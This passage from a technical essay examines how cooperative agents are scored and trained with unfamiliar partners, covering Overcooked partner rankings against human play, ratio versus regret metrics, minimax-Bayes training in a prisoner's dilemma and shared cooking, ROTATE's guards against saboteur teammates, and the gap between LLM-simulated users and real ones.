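- FCP, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which trains an agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of their learning.
- MEP, which adds a bonus for variety within such a population.
- HSP, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which includes partners with preferences of their own.
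- COLE, from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which keeps expanding its population to overcome failures of cooperation within it.

The human ranking came from 145 people aged 18 to 35, whom the researchers recruited through a university. Each played rounds of about a minute with seven agents in each of two kitchens, without knowing which method had produced which agent. These are the ranks of the five methods on Counter Circuit, with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones:

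| Method | Humans | ZSC-Eval partners | Human proxies | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| FCP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with humans | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A developer who relied on self-play partners would have released COLE, which came fourth with humans, and one who relied on human proxies would have released MEP, which came third. On Coordination Ring, the correlations were 0.90 for ZSC-Eval's partners, 0.90 for human proxies and 0.70 for self-play partners. MEP came first there with humans and with all three kinds of artificial partner, so the choice of partners would not have changed which agent the developer released.

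Five methods in two kitchens cannot establish much. There are only 120 ways to order five methods, and self-play came last in every ranking, which raises all the correlations. Without self-play, the correlations are 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80 on Counter Circuit and 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40 on Coordination Ring. ZSC-Eval's partners and the human proxies produced the same order on Coordination Ring, so the only evidence for preferring ZSC-Eval's partners is that the proxies swapped HSP and MEP on Counter Circuit.

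HSP may also have had an advantage in that comparison, because it builds its training partners in much the same way as Wang and colleagues build their test partners. They acknowledge this, though they criticise the same kind of overlap in other tests. HSP did come first with humans on Counter Circuit, so any advantage didn't produce the wrong winner there. The evidence against self-play partners is stronger, because testing with them swapped first and fourth place, but it too comes mostly from one kitchen.

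### What the interquartile mean hides

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Suppose one agent reaches 0.8 of the best response's score with each of 20 partners, while another reaches 0.8 with 15 of them and never delivers a soup with the other five. Both have a BR-Prox of 0.8, although the second agent's plain average is 0.6 and its worst score is zero.

Wang and colleagues chose the interquartile mean for statistical reliability, which is useful when researchers compare training methods over a handful of runs, since one outlier can distort a plain mean. But it suits a safety test poorly, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores and the test is meant to find the partners with whom the agent fails. The interquartile range, which they also recommend reporting, leaves out the same scores. A tail average would include them, and listing the score with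 each partner would keep every result.

### Ratio or difference

Regret uses the difference from the best response's score instead of the ratio. The two can rank agents differently, as in this invented example with a skilled partner and a novice:

| | Score with skilled partner | Score with novice | Ratios | Regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 200 | 20 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| Agent D | 160 | 20 | 0.80, 1.00 | 40, 0 |
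| Agent E | 190 | 10 | 0.95, 0.50 | 10, 10 |

D has the higher average ratio (0.90 against 0.725) and the higher worst ratio (0.80 against 0.50), but E has the lower average regret (10 against 20) and the lower maximum regret (10 against 40). The ranking of D and E therefore depends on whether the tester uses ratios or regret, not on whether they look at the average or the worst case.

Average regret ranks agents in the same order as the expected score, because the benchmark is the same for every agent. An average of ratios can change the order, because it is an expected score with new weights. Each point with the novice counts ten times as much as a point with the skilled partner, because the novice's best possible score is a tenth as large. This weighting is reasonable if every partner has an equal claim to be served about as well as possible. It is hard to justify if each point stands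 for an injury avoided, and in that case the tester should use the difference instead of the ratio.

A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. If the game gave every team an extra 100 points, the average ratios would become 0.933 for D and 0.942 for E, and E would win, but the regrets would not change. If a partner prevents anyone from scoring, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The choice may not matter in practice. Wang and colleagues also tested seven methods on a football simulation, where BR-Prox and plain goal averages ranked the methods in the same order apart from ties. ROTATE, another training method, also uses a normalised score, so the same questions about scale apply to it.

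### Later checks against people

These rankings are now mainly of historical interest because newer methods have overtaken the five. *OvercookedV2* (2025) concludes that the original Overcooked does not meaningfully test coordination with new partners, and Wang and colleagues had already found that two standard kitchens barely separated the methods.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found another case where the method that scored higher with artificial partners scored lower with people. Their method, CEC, trains agents by self-play across a huge number of generated kitchens. In *cross-play*, which pairs agents that the same method produced from different random starting points, CEC scored higher on average over five kitchens than E3T, a method that mixes random moves into the partner's play. But when 80 people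 played on Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, they scored higher with E3T. The difference in kitchens may explain part of the reversal.

The same people rated CEC as the better partner and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC adapts more to its human partner, which lowers the score when that person plays badly. So even before anyone chooses a rule for combining scores, whether E3T or CEC did better with humans depends on what the score measures.

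Another weakness of cross-play is that each method is tested with a different set of partners. Jha and colleagues point out that a method whose agents all walk clockwise will do well in cross-play but may fail with anyone who walks the other way. They therefore also paired agents from different methods, but this test favoured CEC too.

Two Overcooked studies from 2026 report better agreement between results with artificial partners and results with humans. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with partners that learn to avoid certain situations. It came first in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with 40 people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both kitchens and partners during training. Their agent came first in cross-play,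 with human proxies, and with 73 people. In both studies, testing with artificial partners alone would have identified the right winner. However, each winner beat its rivals by a statistically significant margin, and close candidates are harder to rank.

Developers of language-model agents face the same problem when they use other language models as simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to one agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, which tended to give complete information early and rarely pushed back. If release required a 70 per cent success rate, the agent would pass when tested with some simulators but fail with people.

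*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so a fixed correction would not solve this. The simulators also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less accurately, so a simulator that matches the average user may still give a wrong measure of how well the agent serves particular groups.

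Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of rankings in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They used six simulators to rank nine agents that build things such as web apps and games, and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that best matched this ranking, a design from *SimulatorArena* (2025), had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, so it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the highest overall score, which also came closest to real users' general patterns of behaviour, had a correlation of only 0.44, or about 26 pairs. The order of the simulators is uncertain because the gap is only four pairs and a language model labelled the real users' reactions.

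Even so, testers should be careful about judging partners only by how human they seem. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), for example, checks its proxies for the card game Hanabi by how well they predict human moves and how closely their playing style matches human records. A partner could pass such checks and still respond the same way to good and bad work. In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. One agent delivered the image files and the other only text prompts for making them, but the simulated user told both that the result was perfect.

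## Prisoner's dilemma and shared cooking: training against the worst partner distribution

The weights on partners matter in training as well as in testing, because an agent learns most from the partners it meets most often. Villin and colleagues trained agents while continually shifting the weights towards the partner distribution that was worst for the agent's current policy. They compared this with the usual equal-weight training in a short prisoner's dilemma and a version of Overcooked, and measured each trained policy's average score, worst-case score and largest regret.

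### The game between the agent and nature

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for agents in unknown environments, using an older idea from statistics. Villin and colleagues replaced the environments with partners. The agent picks a policy $\pi$, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks a partner distribution $\beta$. The agent receives the expected score $U(\pi,\beta)$, and nature receives $-U(\pi,\beta)$. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. This assumption is reasonable for the general public, whose make-up doesn't depend on the policy a developer picks. It is less so for fraudsters, who look for products they can exploit.

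If the policy is fixed, the worst distribution gives the same number as the worst single partner:

$$\min_\beta U(\pi,\beta)=\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

An agent's lowest expected score over all partner distributions equals its lowest score against any single partner, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest entry and a distribution can put all its probability on one partner. Agent C in the three-agent table scores 80, 70 and 25. No weighting of those scores gives less than 25, and full weight on the exploiter gives exactly 25. Similarly, an agent's highest expected regret equals its highest regret against any single partner.

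Distributions matter when the policy can still change. Suppose an agent meets one oncoming driver, has to choose a side of the road, and scores 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. If the agent knows which side the driver keeps to, it can match the driver and score 1. But if it knows only that half of all drivers keep left and half keep right, no policy can average more than 0.5. The agent can guarantee an average of 0.5 against any driver by tossing a coin. So 0.5 is both the highest average the agent can guarantee and its best average against the worst distribution of drivers. This number is the *value* of the game.

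The minimax theorem guarantees that a value exists if the expected score is linear in each side's probabilities. To apply it, Villin and colleagues treat a policy that randomises as a probability distribution $\phi$ over deterministic policies $d$, which gives

$$U(\pi,\beta)=\sum_d\sum_\sigma \phi(d)\,\beta(\sigma)\,U(d,\sigma).$$

With finitely many partners, situations, actions and rounds, it follows that

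$$\max_\pi\min_\beta U(\pi,\beta)=\min_\beta\max_\pi U(\pi,\beta).$$

This argument works for partners whose policies are fixed, but Villin and colleagues also include a copy of the agent among its partners, and the copy changes whenever the agent does. Two copies that always keep left never crash, nor do two that always keep right, but two that each toss a coin to pick a side crash half the time. The mixture's score is therefore not the average of its parts' scores, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case.

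A policy that solves the game scores at least the game's value under every distribution over the partner set. A policy trained with equal weights has no such guarantee, because it is only optimal if the weights really are equal. The policy and the worst distribution have to be found together, because an agent trained only for the worst distribution can still do badly under another one. For example, an agent that always keeps left is a best response to the half-and-half distribution, just as the coin-tosser is, but it scores zero if everyone keeps right.

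For minimax regret, the agent chooses $\pi$ to minimise the average regret $\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)R(\pi,\sigma)$, and nature chooses the partner distribution $\beta$ to maximise it. In the three-agent table, the value of this game is 17.1, which is the regret of the mixture of A and C with every partner.

This depends on a benchmark that is given the partner's identity. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker benchmark that is given only the distribution, and show that the game then generally has no value, meaning that the regret under best play depends on whether the agent or nature moves first. In the driving example, an agent that learns the distribution first can match this benchmark, so its regret is zero. An agent that has to commit first can do no better than toss a coin. If nature then makes everyone keep left, the benchmark scores 1 and the agent 0.5, so the agent's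 regret is 0.5.

In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, nature can choose any partner distribution. They mention that a developer with some idea of the true distribution could restrict nature to distributions near it, and *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) discusses such restrictions for teams that face an opposing team.

### How the training works

Training starts with a random policy and equal weights, and then repeats three steps:

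1. Measure the policy's score with every partner. For the regret version, subtract each score from an estimate of the best response's score.
2. Shift the weights towards partners with low scores, or towards partners with high regrets.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its expected score under the current weights.

If $u_t$ is the list of scores at step $t$ and $r_t$ the list of regrets, the weights change by

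$$\beta_{t+1}=P(\beta_t-\eta\,u_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\beta_{t+1}=P(\beta_t+\eta\,r_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $P$ moves the result to the nearest valid probability distribution. Take agent C, equal weights and a step size of 0.001. In the maximin version, C's low score with the exploiter raises the exploiter's weight from 0.333 to 0.367. In the regret version the exploiter's weight drops slightly, to 0.330, because C's regret with the exploiter is 15 and its regret with each of the others is 20.

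The third step is the same in both versions because the best response's score does not depend on the agent's policy. Choosing between maximin and minimax regret therefore affects training only through the partners the agent practises with.

The procedure returns a randomly chosen pair of policy and weights from its iterations. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of environments and a policy that stores separate action probabilities for every possible history, the procedure gets close to a point where small changes no longer help. The proof does not extend to neural networks, which do not store separate probabilities for each history.

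### Partners with whom nobody does well

Maximin training can fail completely if every policy does equally badly with some partner. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that nature could simply pick a world in which all rewards are zero. Suppose that a hopeless partner joins the three-agent table and gives every agent a score of 5:

| Agent | Ordinary | Error-prone | Exploitative | Hopeless | Worst | Largest regret |
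|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

B loses its lead under maximin and all three agents tie, as they did with the partner who blocks the serving point in Overcooked. Someone choosing between finished agents could break the tie by comparing the next-lowest scores, which puts B ahead again. The problem is harder to fix in training, because nature moves all the weight to the hopeless partner. Every change to the policy then leaves the score at 5, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

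In the regret version, nature gains nothing by choosing the hopeless partner, with whom regret is always zero, so training concentrates on partners with whom the agent could do better. Villin and colleagues give this as their main argument for regret. The drawback is that using regret requires finding a best response to every partner.

Because of this drawback, they also state a condition under which training on the worst-case score remains usable. For every partner, at least two policies must score differently. This excludes only partners with whom every policy scores the same. If A scored 6 with the hopeless partner and the others still scored 5, the set would meet the condition, and maximin would choose A for that one-point advantage even though B scores 30 more with the exploiter. Using regret doesn't remove every difficult partner either, and *ROTATE* (2025) limits the worst case to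 competent teammates.

### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough to calculate every score and gradient exactly. The payoffs are the same as in Axelrod's tournaments, except that mutual cooperation earns each player 4 points per round instead of 3. A player can score at most 15, by defecting in all three rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

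The nine training partners were all simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one moved at random. Two played Tit for Tat, differing only in their opening move, and two did the opposite of what the agent had just done. Another cooperated until the agent defected, and the last defected until the agent cooperated. The agent also played against a copy of itself.

For the test, they generated 512 partners by randomly altering the training partners' probabilities of cooperating. These are the results, including those of an agent trained only with its own copies and one that moves at random:

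| Policy | Training: average | Training: worst | Training: largest regret | Test: average | Test: worst | Test: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Random | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

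With the training partners, each of the first three policies scores best on the measure it was trained for, as the theory predicts. A developer would therefore release a different policy depending on which measure they chose. Self-play does worse than random moves on every measure, with both sets of partners.

The equal-weight policy opens by cooperating, retaliates against a first-round defection, and defects in the last round, when its partner can no longer respond. The minimax-regret policy opens by cooperating about seven times in ten. It usually cooperates in the second round if its partner cooperated in the first, and defects for the rest of the game if its partner defected. The maximin policy always opens by defecting.

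No policy can earn more than 1 point per round from a partner that always defects, so the highest possible worst-case score over three rounds is 3. To reach it, a policy must defect in every round against such a partner. During maximin training, nature put its probability weight on the partner that always defects, so the agent learned to answer defection with defection but got no practice with partners who cooperate. Its action probabilities after a partner's cooperation stayed at about one half, so if a partner cooperates in the first round, the policy acts almost at random in each of the two remaining rounds.

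The maximin rule doesn't require this. A policy that defects against defectors and responds sensibly to cooperators has the same worst-case score, so the rule treats the two as equally good. Once the agent reached 3 points with the defector, its training didn't reward learning how to respond to cooperators. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes the same problem with regret in training on generated game levels. Once training uses only the levels with the highest regret, the agent may stop improving while better policies are still available.

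Villin and colleagues infer that some other policy could keep the worst-case score of 3 and improve both the average and the largest regret. The average could rise, but the largest regret could not fall, at least with this set of partners. Any policy that guarantees 3 points must defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of it will therefore defect in all three rounds and earn 3 points each, while two copies of a cooperative policy would earn 12 each. The difference is the maximin policy's regret of 9. When the partner set includes a copy of the agent, the agent can reduce this regret only by giving up some of its guarantee against defectors.

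Surprisingly, the maximin policy has the highest average with the test partners, and the equal-weight policy drops to second. The likely reason is that the test partners behave more randomly than the training partners. If a partner's moves don't depend on what the agent does, defecting earns exactly one point more per round than cooperating, so a policy that defects often does better with more random partners. Villin and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, someone who released the maximin policy for its high average would be releasing an agent that succeeded by defecting and that earns only a quarter of the available points when paired with a copy of itself.

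*A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, an earlier version of the work submitted to a 2024 workshop, used four training partners and 32 test partners that had random policies and no built-in similarity to the training partners. The maximin policy again had the highest test average, 8.65. The minimax-regret policy had the lowest worst-case regret in training, 2.11, but this rose to 8.45 in the test. An untrained policy that moved at random had the lowest worst-case regret in the test, 4.5.

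### The guarantee for nearby partners

In the later experiment, Villin and colleagues kept the test partners close to the training partners, because their guarantee only covers partners of that kind. They measure the distance between two partners by comparing their action probabilities at every point in the game, adding up the differences over the possible actions, and taking the largest total:

$$d(\sigma,\sigma')=\max_h\sum_b\big|\sigma(b\mid h)-\sigma'(b\mid h)\big|.$$

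A training set is an *ε-net* for a wider set of partners if every partner in that set is within $\varepsilon$ of some training partner. The experiment used $\varepsilon=0.5$, so with two possible moves, a test partner's probability of cooperating could differ by up to 0.25 from that of the nearest training partner.

If two partners are closer than $\varepsilon$, an agent's scores with them differ by less than

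$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^2\,\rho_{\max}}{2},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one round. The number of rounds is squared because a different move affects the current round and can also change every round after it. The maximin policy's worst-case score over the wider set can therefore fall below its worst-case score in training by less than this amount. For the minimax-regret policy, the largest regret can rise by less than twice the amount.

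In the prisoner's dilemma, the permitted loss is

$$\frac{0.5\times 3^2\times 5}{2}=11.25,$$

out of a maximum of 15 points. The maximin policy's worst score in training was 3, so the guarantee is only that its score with nearby partners stays above −8.25, and no score in this game can be negative anyway. For regret, the permitted increase is 22.5, which is more than the largest regret anyone could have. The guarantee is correct but gives no information here. The policies did much better than it requires. The maximin policy's worst score did not change at all in the test, and the largest regrets of the other two rose by less than 0.7.

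Limiting the permitted loss to one point requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.044, which lets a partner's probability of cooperating differ by only 2.2 percentage points. The condition is far stricter for longer encounters. In a 200-move match, like those in Axelrod's first tournament, a difference of half a percentage point already permits a loss of 1,000 points, the maximum total. A developer also cannot check the condition for human partners, because it concerns what a person would do in every possible situation.

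The guarantee doesn't extend to the average score. Villin and colleagues note that the partners met in use might all resemble the worst partner in training, in which case the average could be as low as the worst case. Near-copies can distort the average in use, as they can in a benchmark.

They also repeated the test with partners at different distances. As the partners grew less familiar, the equal-weight policy lost the most, the minimax-regret policy's largest regret rose slightly, and the maximin policy's worst score stayed the same. That stability is less impressive than it looks, because the maximin policy's worst partner was its own copy, which stays the same however much the others change.

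### Shared cooking

The second experiment used Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which chefs make tomato soup and each sees only part of the kitchen. It comes from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Because the agents were neural networks, Villin and colleagues could no longer calculate scores exactly and estimated them from play.

They trained ten partners to practise with and another ten for the test. The partners learned in small groups, so that each group could develop its own habits. They also differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and in how strongly they disliked losses. The two populations came from the same procedure with different random seeds, which makes this an easier test than one with people. A third set of partners came from Melting Pot itself. These are the scores over two kitchens, with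 standard errors from three training runs:

| Partners | Training method | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Maximin | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 266.0 ± 7.9 |
| Training | Minimax regret | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 230.7 ± 28.2 |
| Training | Equal weights | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 357.6 ± 16.1 |
| Test | Maximin | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
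| Test | Minimax regret | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| Test | Equal weights | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Melting Pot | Maximin | 273.8 ± 4.9 | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 118.0 ± 7.1 |
| Melting Pot | Minimax regret | 206.8 ± 12.6 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 187.1 ± 13.0 |
| Melting Pot | Equal weights | 171.8 ± 21.1 | 106.3 ± 9.3 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |

In shared cooking, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the scoring rule makes little difference to which training method does best. Maximin training has the best average and worst-case scores with all three sets of partners, and also the lowest maximum regret with Melting Pot's partners. Minimax-regret training has a lower maximum regret with the other two sets, by 35 and 18 points, but the standard error is 28, so chance could explain both differences.

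Maximin training surprisingly beat equal-weight training by 57 points on the average score with the training partners, even though equal-weight training is the one that optimizes that average directly. Some policy averages at least 267 with these partners, but equal-weight training failed to find such a policy within the same 40 million steps. The result is evidence about how well the training worked, and it gives no reason to rank finished agents by their worst-case scores.

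Villin and colleagues offer two explanations for the results. One is that their estimates of the best responses were poor, which would hurt regret training. They estimated each best response by training a specialist for 10 million steps. If a specialist reaches only 200 points with a partner when 300 are possible, the agent's regret with that partner looks 100 points too small, and the partner gets too little weight. Poor estimates could explain why regret training did worse than maximin training, but not why both beat equal weights, because maximin training doesn't use best responses.

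The other explanation is that the moving weights act as a *curriculum*, giving the policy more practice with a partner it is failing with, then shifting practice to others once it improves. The learning curves fit this account. In one of the kitchens, equal-weight training never scored much above zero with at least one partner, while the methods with moving weights learned faster. One could test this explanation by training with moving weights and then finishing with equal ones. If the curriculum is what helps, the resulting agent should have a higher average score than one trained with equal weights throughout.

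In this experiment, Villin and colleagues also gave the agent a 5 per cent chance of practising with a partner picked at random, to keep the score estimates for every partner up to date. The agent therefore always had some practice with partners outside the worst distribution, which may be why the cooking results showed nothing like the maximin policy's coin-tossing.

The standard errors measure variation between training runs. All the runs used the same partners, so the errors don't measure how much the scores would vary with ten different partners. That variation could be large. The maximin policy's worst score fell 71 per cent, from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the test partners, even though the two populations differed only in their random seed. The worst training score was therefore not a minimum for scores with new partners.

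The choice of training partners may also have mattered as much as their weights. Melting Pot's developers had trained their own agents for a billion steps, 25 times as many, but without these partners, and those agents averaged between 79 and 102 on Melting Pot's test. Even training with equal weights reached 172. The comparison is rough because the settings differed slightly.

### Choosing an agent and training one

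A developer can train agents with a different rule from the one used to score the finished agents. Even a developer who cared only about the average score should have picked the cooking agent trained on the worst partner distribution. The same was true on both prisoner's dilemma test sets, though probably for a different reason, since the partners' noise there rewarded defection.

Later Overcooked research treats emphasis on difficult partners as a separate training technique. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes choosing hard partners more often as a smooth approximation to training for the worst case. Its own comparison gives all partners equal weight, because a method that also got a favourable choice of partners would have an unfair advantage. By that standard, a comparison between two training methods is hard to interpret if only one of them adjusts its partner weights.

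*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a training method that picks combinations of kitchen and partner for the agent to practise with. As in the cooking experiment, picking by low score worked better than picking by high regret, in this case when the agent was tested with a human proxy. However, the method sometimes picked combinations too hard for the agent to learn from, a milder form of the problem with the hopeless partner.

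A developer can also raise the worst-case score without putting extra weight on bad partners. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained with larger and more varied populations scored higher with their worst unfamiliar partner on the same training budget. In Overcooked, agents trained by self-play or with FCP scored zero with their worst unfamiliar partner.

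## ROTATE: keeping saboteurs out of the worst case

Villin and colleagues changed the weights on a fixed set of partners. A developer can also use a program to generate new partners that expose the agent's weaknesses, and so avoid guessing in advance which partners matter. If the program is rewarded for lowering the agent's score, it may produce partners with whom nobody could succeed. If it is rewarded for raising the agent's regret, it may produce saboteurs. ROTATE, a training method for cooperative agents, uses regret but is designed to exclude saboteurs. This makes sense for teamwork, but it can remove partners that a safety test should include.

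### Regret in the design of mazes

The approach began with training environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted agents that could find their way through unfamiliar mazes, so they had a program, the adversary, place the walls and the goal. Random placement rarely produced anything like a maze. An adversary trained to minimise the agent's score walled off the goal, like the partner who blocks the serving point in Overcooked. Dennis and colleagues matched random placement to Laplace's equal weights and score-minimising to Wald's maximin rule. Their method, PAIRED, follows Savage's minimax-regret rule.

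PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the score of the agent in training. The adversary gets no reward for unsolvable mazes, which both agents fail, or for easy ones, which both solve. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the other agent can't, so it has to build harder mazes as the agent improves.

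The antagonist's score is only an estimate of the best possible score. Dennis and colleagues subtracted the agent's average result from the antagonist's best result over several attempts. This overstates regret when results depend on luck, since even two identical agents would usually show some.

They also proved that minimax regret avoids unnecessary failures under certain conditions. Suppose every success scores between 80 and 100, every failure scores between 0 and 20, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 20 in any maze. A policy that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 60 there, so it can't be the minimax regret policy. It could still have the higher average score if it scored slightly higher in enough other mazes.

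The theorem requires a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Such a policy may not exist when partners differ, as with the oncoming drivers who keep to different sides of the road.

### From mazes to teammates

*ROTATE* replaces the generated maze with a generated teammate, and calls the quantity to be minimised *cooperative regret*:

$$R(\pi,\sigma,s)=V^*(s,\sigma)-V(s;\pi,\sigma).$$

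Here $V(s;\pi,\sigma)$ is the expected score from situation $s$ when agent $\pi$ plays with teammate $\sigma$, and $V^*(s,\sigma)$ is the score when the best response to $\sigma$ replaces $\pi$. At the start of the game, the formula gives the same regret as in earlier sections. It can also measure regret from the middle of a game.

For a fixed partner distribution, minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising expected score, since the benchmark is the same for every agent. Minimising worst-case regret is not equivalent to maximising the worst-case score, because an agent's largest regret and its lowest score can come from different partners. Agent C in the three-agent table has its lowest score with the exploiter but its largest regret with the other two partners.

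*ROTATE* argues for minimising the largest regret because the partner distribution is unknown. An agent with no regret with any teammate would have the highest expected score under every distribution, but *ROTATE* acknowledges that such an agent may not exist. If it doesn't, minimax regret can lower the average score. In the table, C's average with equal weights is about eight points below A's.

Training repeats two phases 20 or 30 times, depending on the task. In the first, the agent's policy stays fixed while a new teammate learns to raise the agent's regret and a second program learns to approximate the best response to that teammate. The teammate then joins a growing collection, and in the second phase the agent trains with partners drawn from it with equal probability. ROTATE therefore uses worst-case regret to build the partner set, but trains the agent to maximise its equal-weight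 average performance across that set. Concentrating on the highest-regret teammates could waste practice on regret the agent cannot reduce.

### How sabotage raises regret

Since regret is a difference, a teammate can raise it by doing better with its best response or by doing worse with the agent. A small game from *ROTATE* shows how the second route can lead to a bad teammate. The entries are the team's score:

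| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate plays X, the agent scores 5 whatever it does and has no regret. If the teammate plays Y, an agent that chooses B has a regret of 1. A teammate that maximises this agent's regret will play Y, even though this limits the team to 1 point instead of 5. So searching for high regret can still lead to the partner with whom everyone does worst.

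The obvious remedy is to require competence, meaning that some partner can do well with the teammate. A teammate is competent from the start of the game if it scores at least some threshold $K$ with its best response. To encourage this, the trainer can add $\lambda$ times that score to the teammate's reward. If the agent always plays B, the teammate then receives $5\lambda$ for X and $1+\lambda$ for Y, so it prefers X when $\lambda$ exceeds one quarter.

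ROTATE's first theorem gives a general guarantee. Let $M$ be the highest score that any teammate can reach with its best response, and let $m$ be the agent's lowest score with any teammate. A teammate that maximises the combined reward must satisfy

$$U^*(\sigma)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}M+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}m.$$

In the small game, $M$ is 5 and $m$ is 0, so $\lambda=1.5$ guarantees a best-response score of at least 3. As $\lambda$ grows, the guarantee approaches the best possible score.

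This condition covers only games in which the teammate plays with its best response from the start. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot cook in a narrow corridor kitchen. The robot cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it makes a safety stop and blocks the kitchen for the rest of the game. Its best response always keeps clear, so the robot counts as competent. An agent that doesn't know to keep clear triggers the stop, and then no partner could finish a dish.

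Suppose the robot and its best response deliver ten soups, and a clumsy agent would deliver six if the robot never stopped. If the stop cuts the agent's total to one, the agent's regret rises from four soups to nine. The robot's score with its best response is still ten, so the competence condition doesn't discourage the stop.

A robot might also stop like this because its designer cared about safety. *ROTATE* therefore defines sabotage as a property of the training objective, not of the behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if it rewards a teammate for making success impossible in situations that only the tested agent reaches. Lowering the agent's score isn't sabotage in itself. For example, a teammate that passes onions across the counter may do badly with an agent that expects to carry them around it, but the agent can learn to work with that teammate.

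### Competence in the middle of a game

ROTATE's remedy is to measure both regret and competence from situations that arise during play. The teammate's reward becomes

$$J(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[R(\pi,\sigma,s)+\lambda_1V^*(s,\sigma)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{best response}}\big[R(\pi,\sigma,s)+\lambda_2V^*(s,\sigma)\big].$$

The first average is over situations the teammate reaches with the tested agent, and the second is over those it reaches with its best response. To estimate these values, the trainer swaps partners partway through a game. In the robot's kitchen, the best response would sometimes take over after the robot had stopped. It could deliver nothing from there, so $V^*$ and the regret would both be zero. The robot would gain nothing from the situations after its stop and would lose the competence reward it could have earned in them.

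Swapping partners in the other direction discourages secret handshakes, in which a teammate learns to cooperate only with a partner that has made some agreed opening move. If the tested agent sometimes takes over after the best response has made that move, the teammate can no longer use the move to identify its partner.

The second theorem is similar to the first. If $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, then a weighted average of $V^*$ over the situations reached in play is at least

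$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}M'+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}m',$$

where $M'$ and $m'$ correspond to $M$ and $m$ but are averages over situations in play. The weights used in the main experiments add up to between 6 and 20, so $M'$ makes up between 75 and 91 per cent of the guarantee.

The guarantee applies to an average, so a teammate can satisfy it and still make success impossible in a few rarely reached situations. It also assumes that training finds the teammate with the highest possible reward, which real training may not do. In one task, two of ROTATE's 30 generated teammates learned to stand idle and scored zero with everyone. The theorems also don't prove that practising with competent teammates improves the agent, which only experiments can show.

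### The sabotage game

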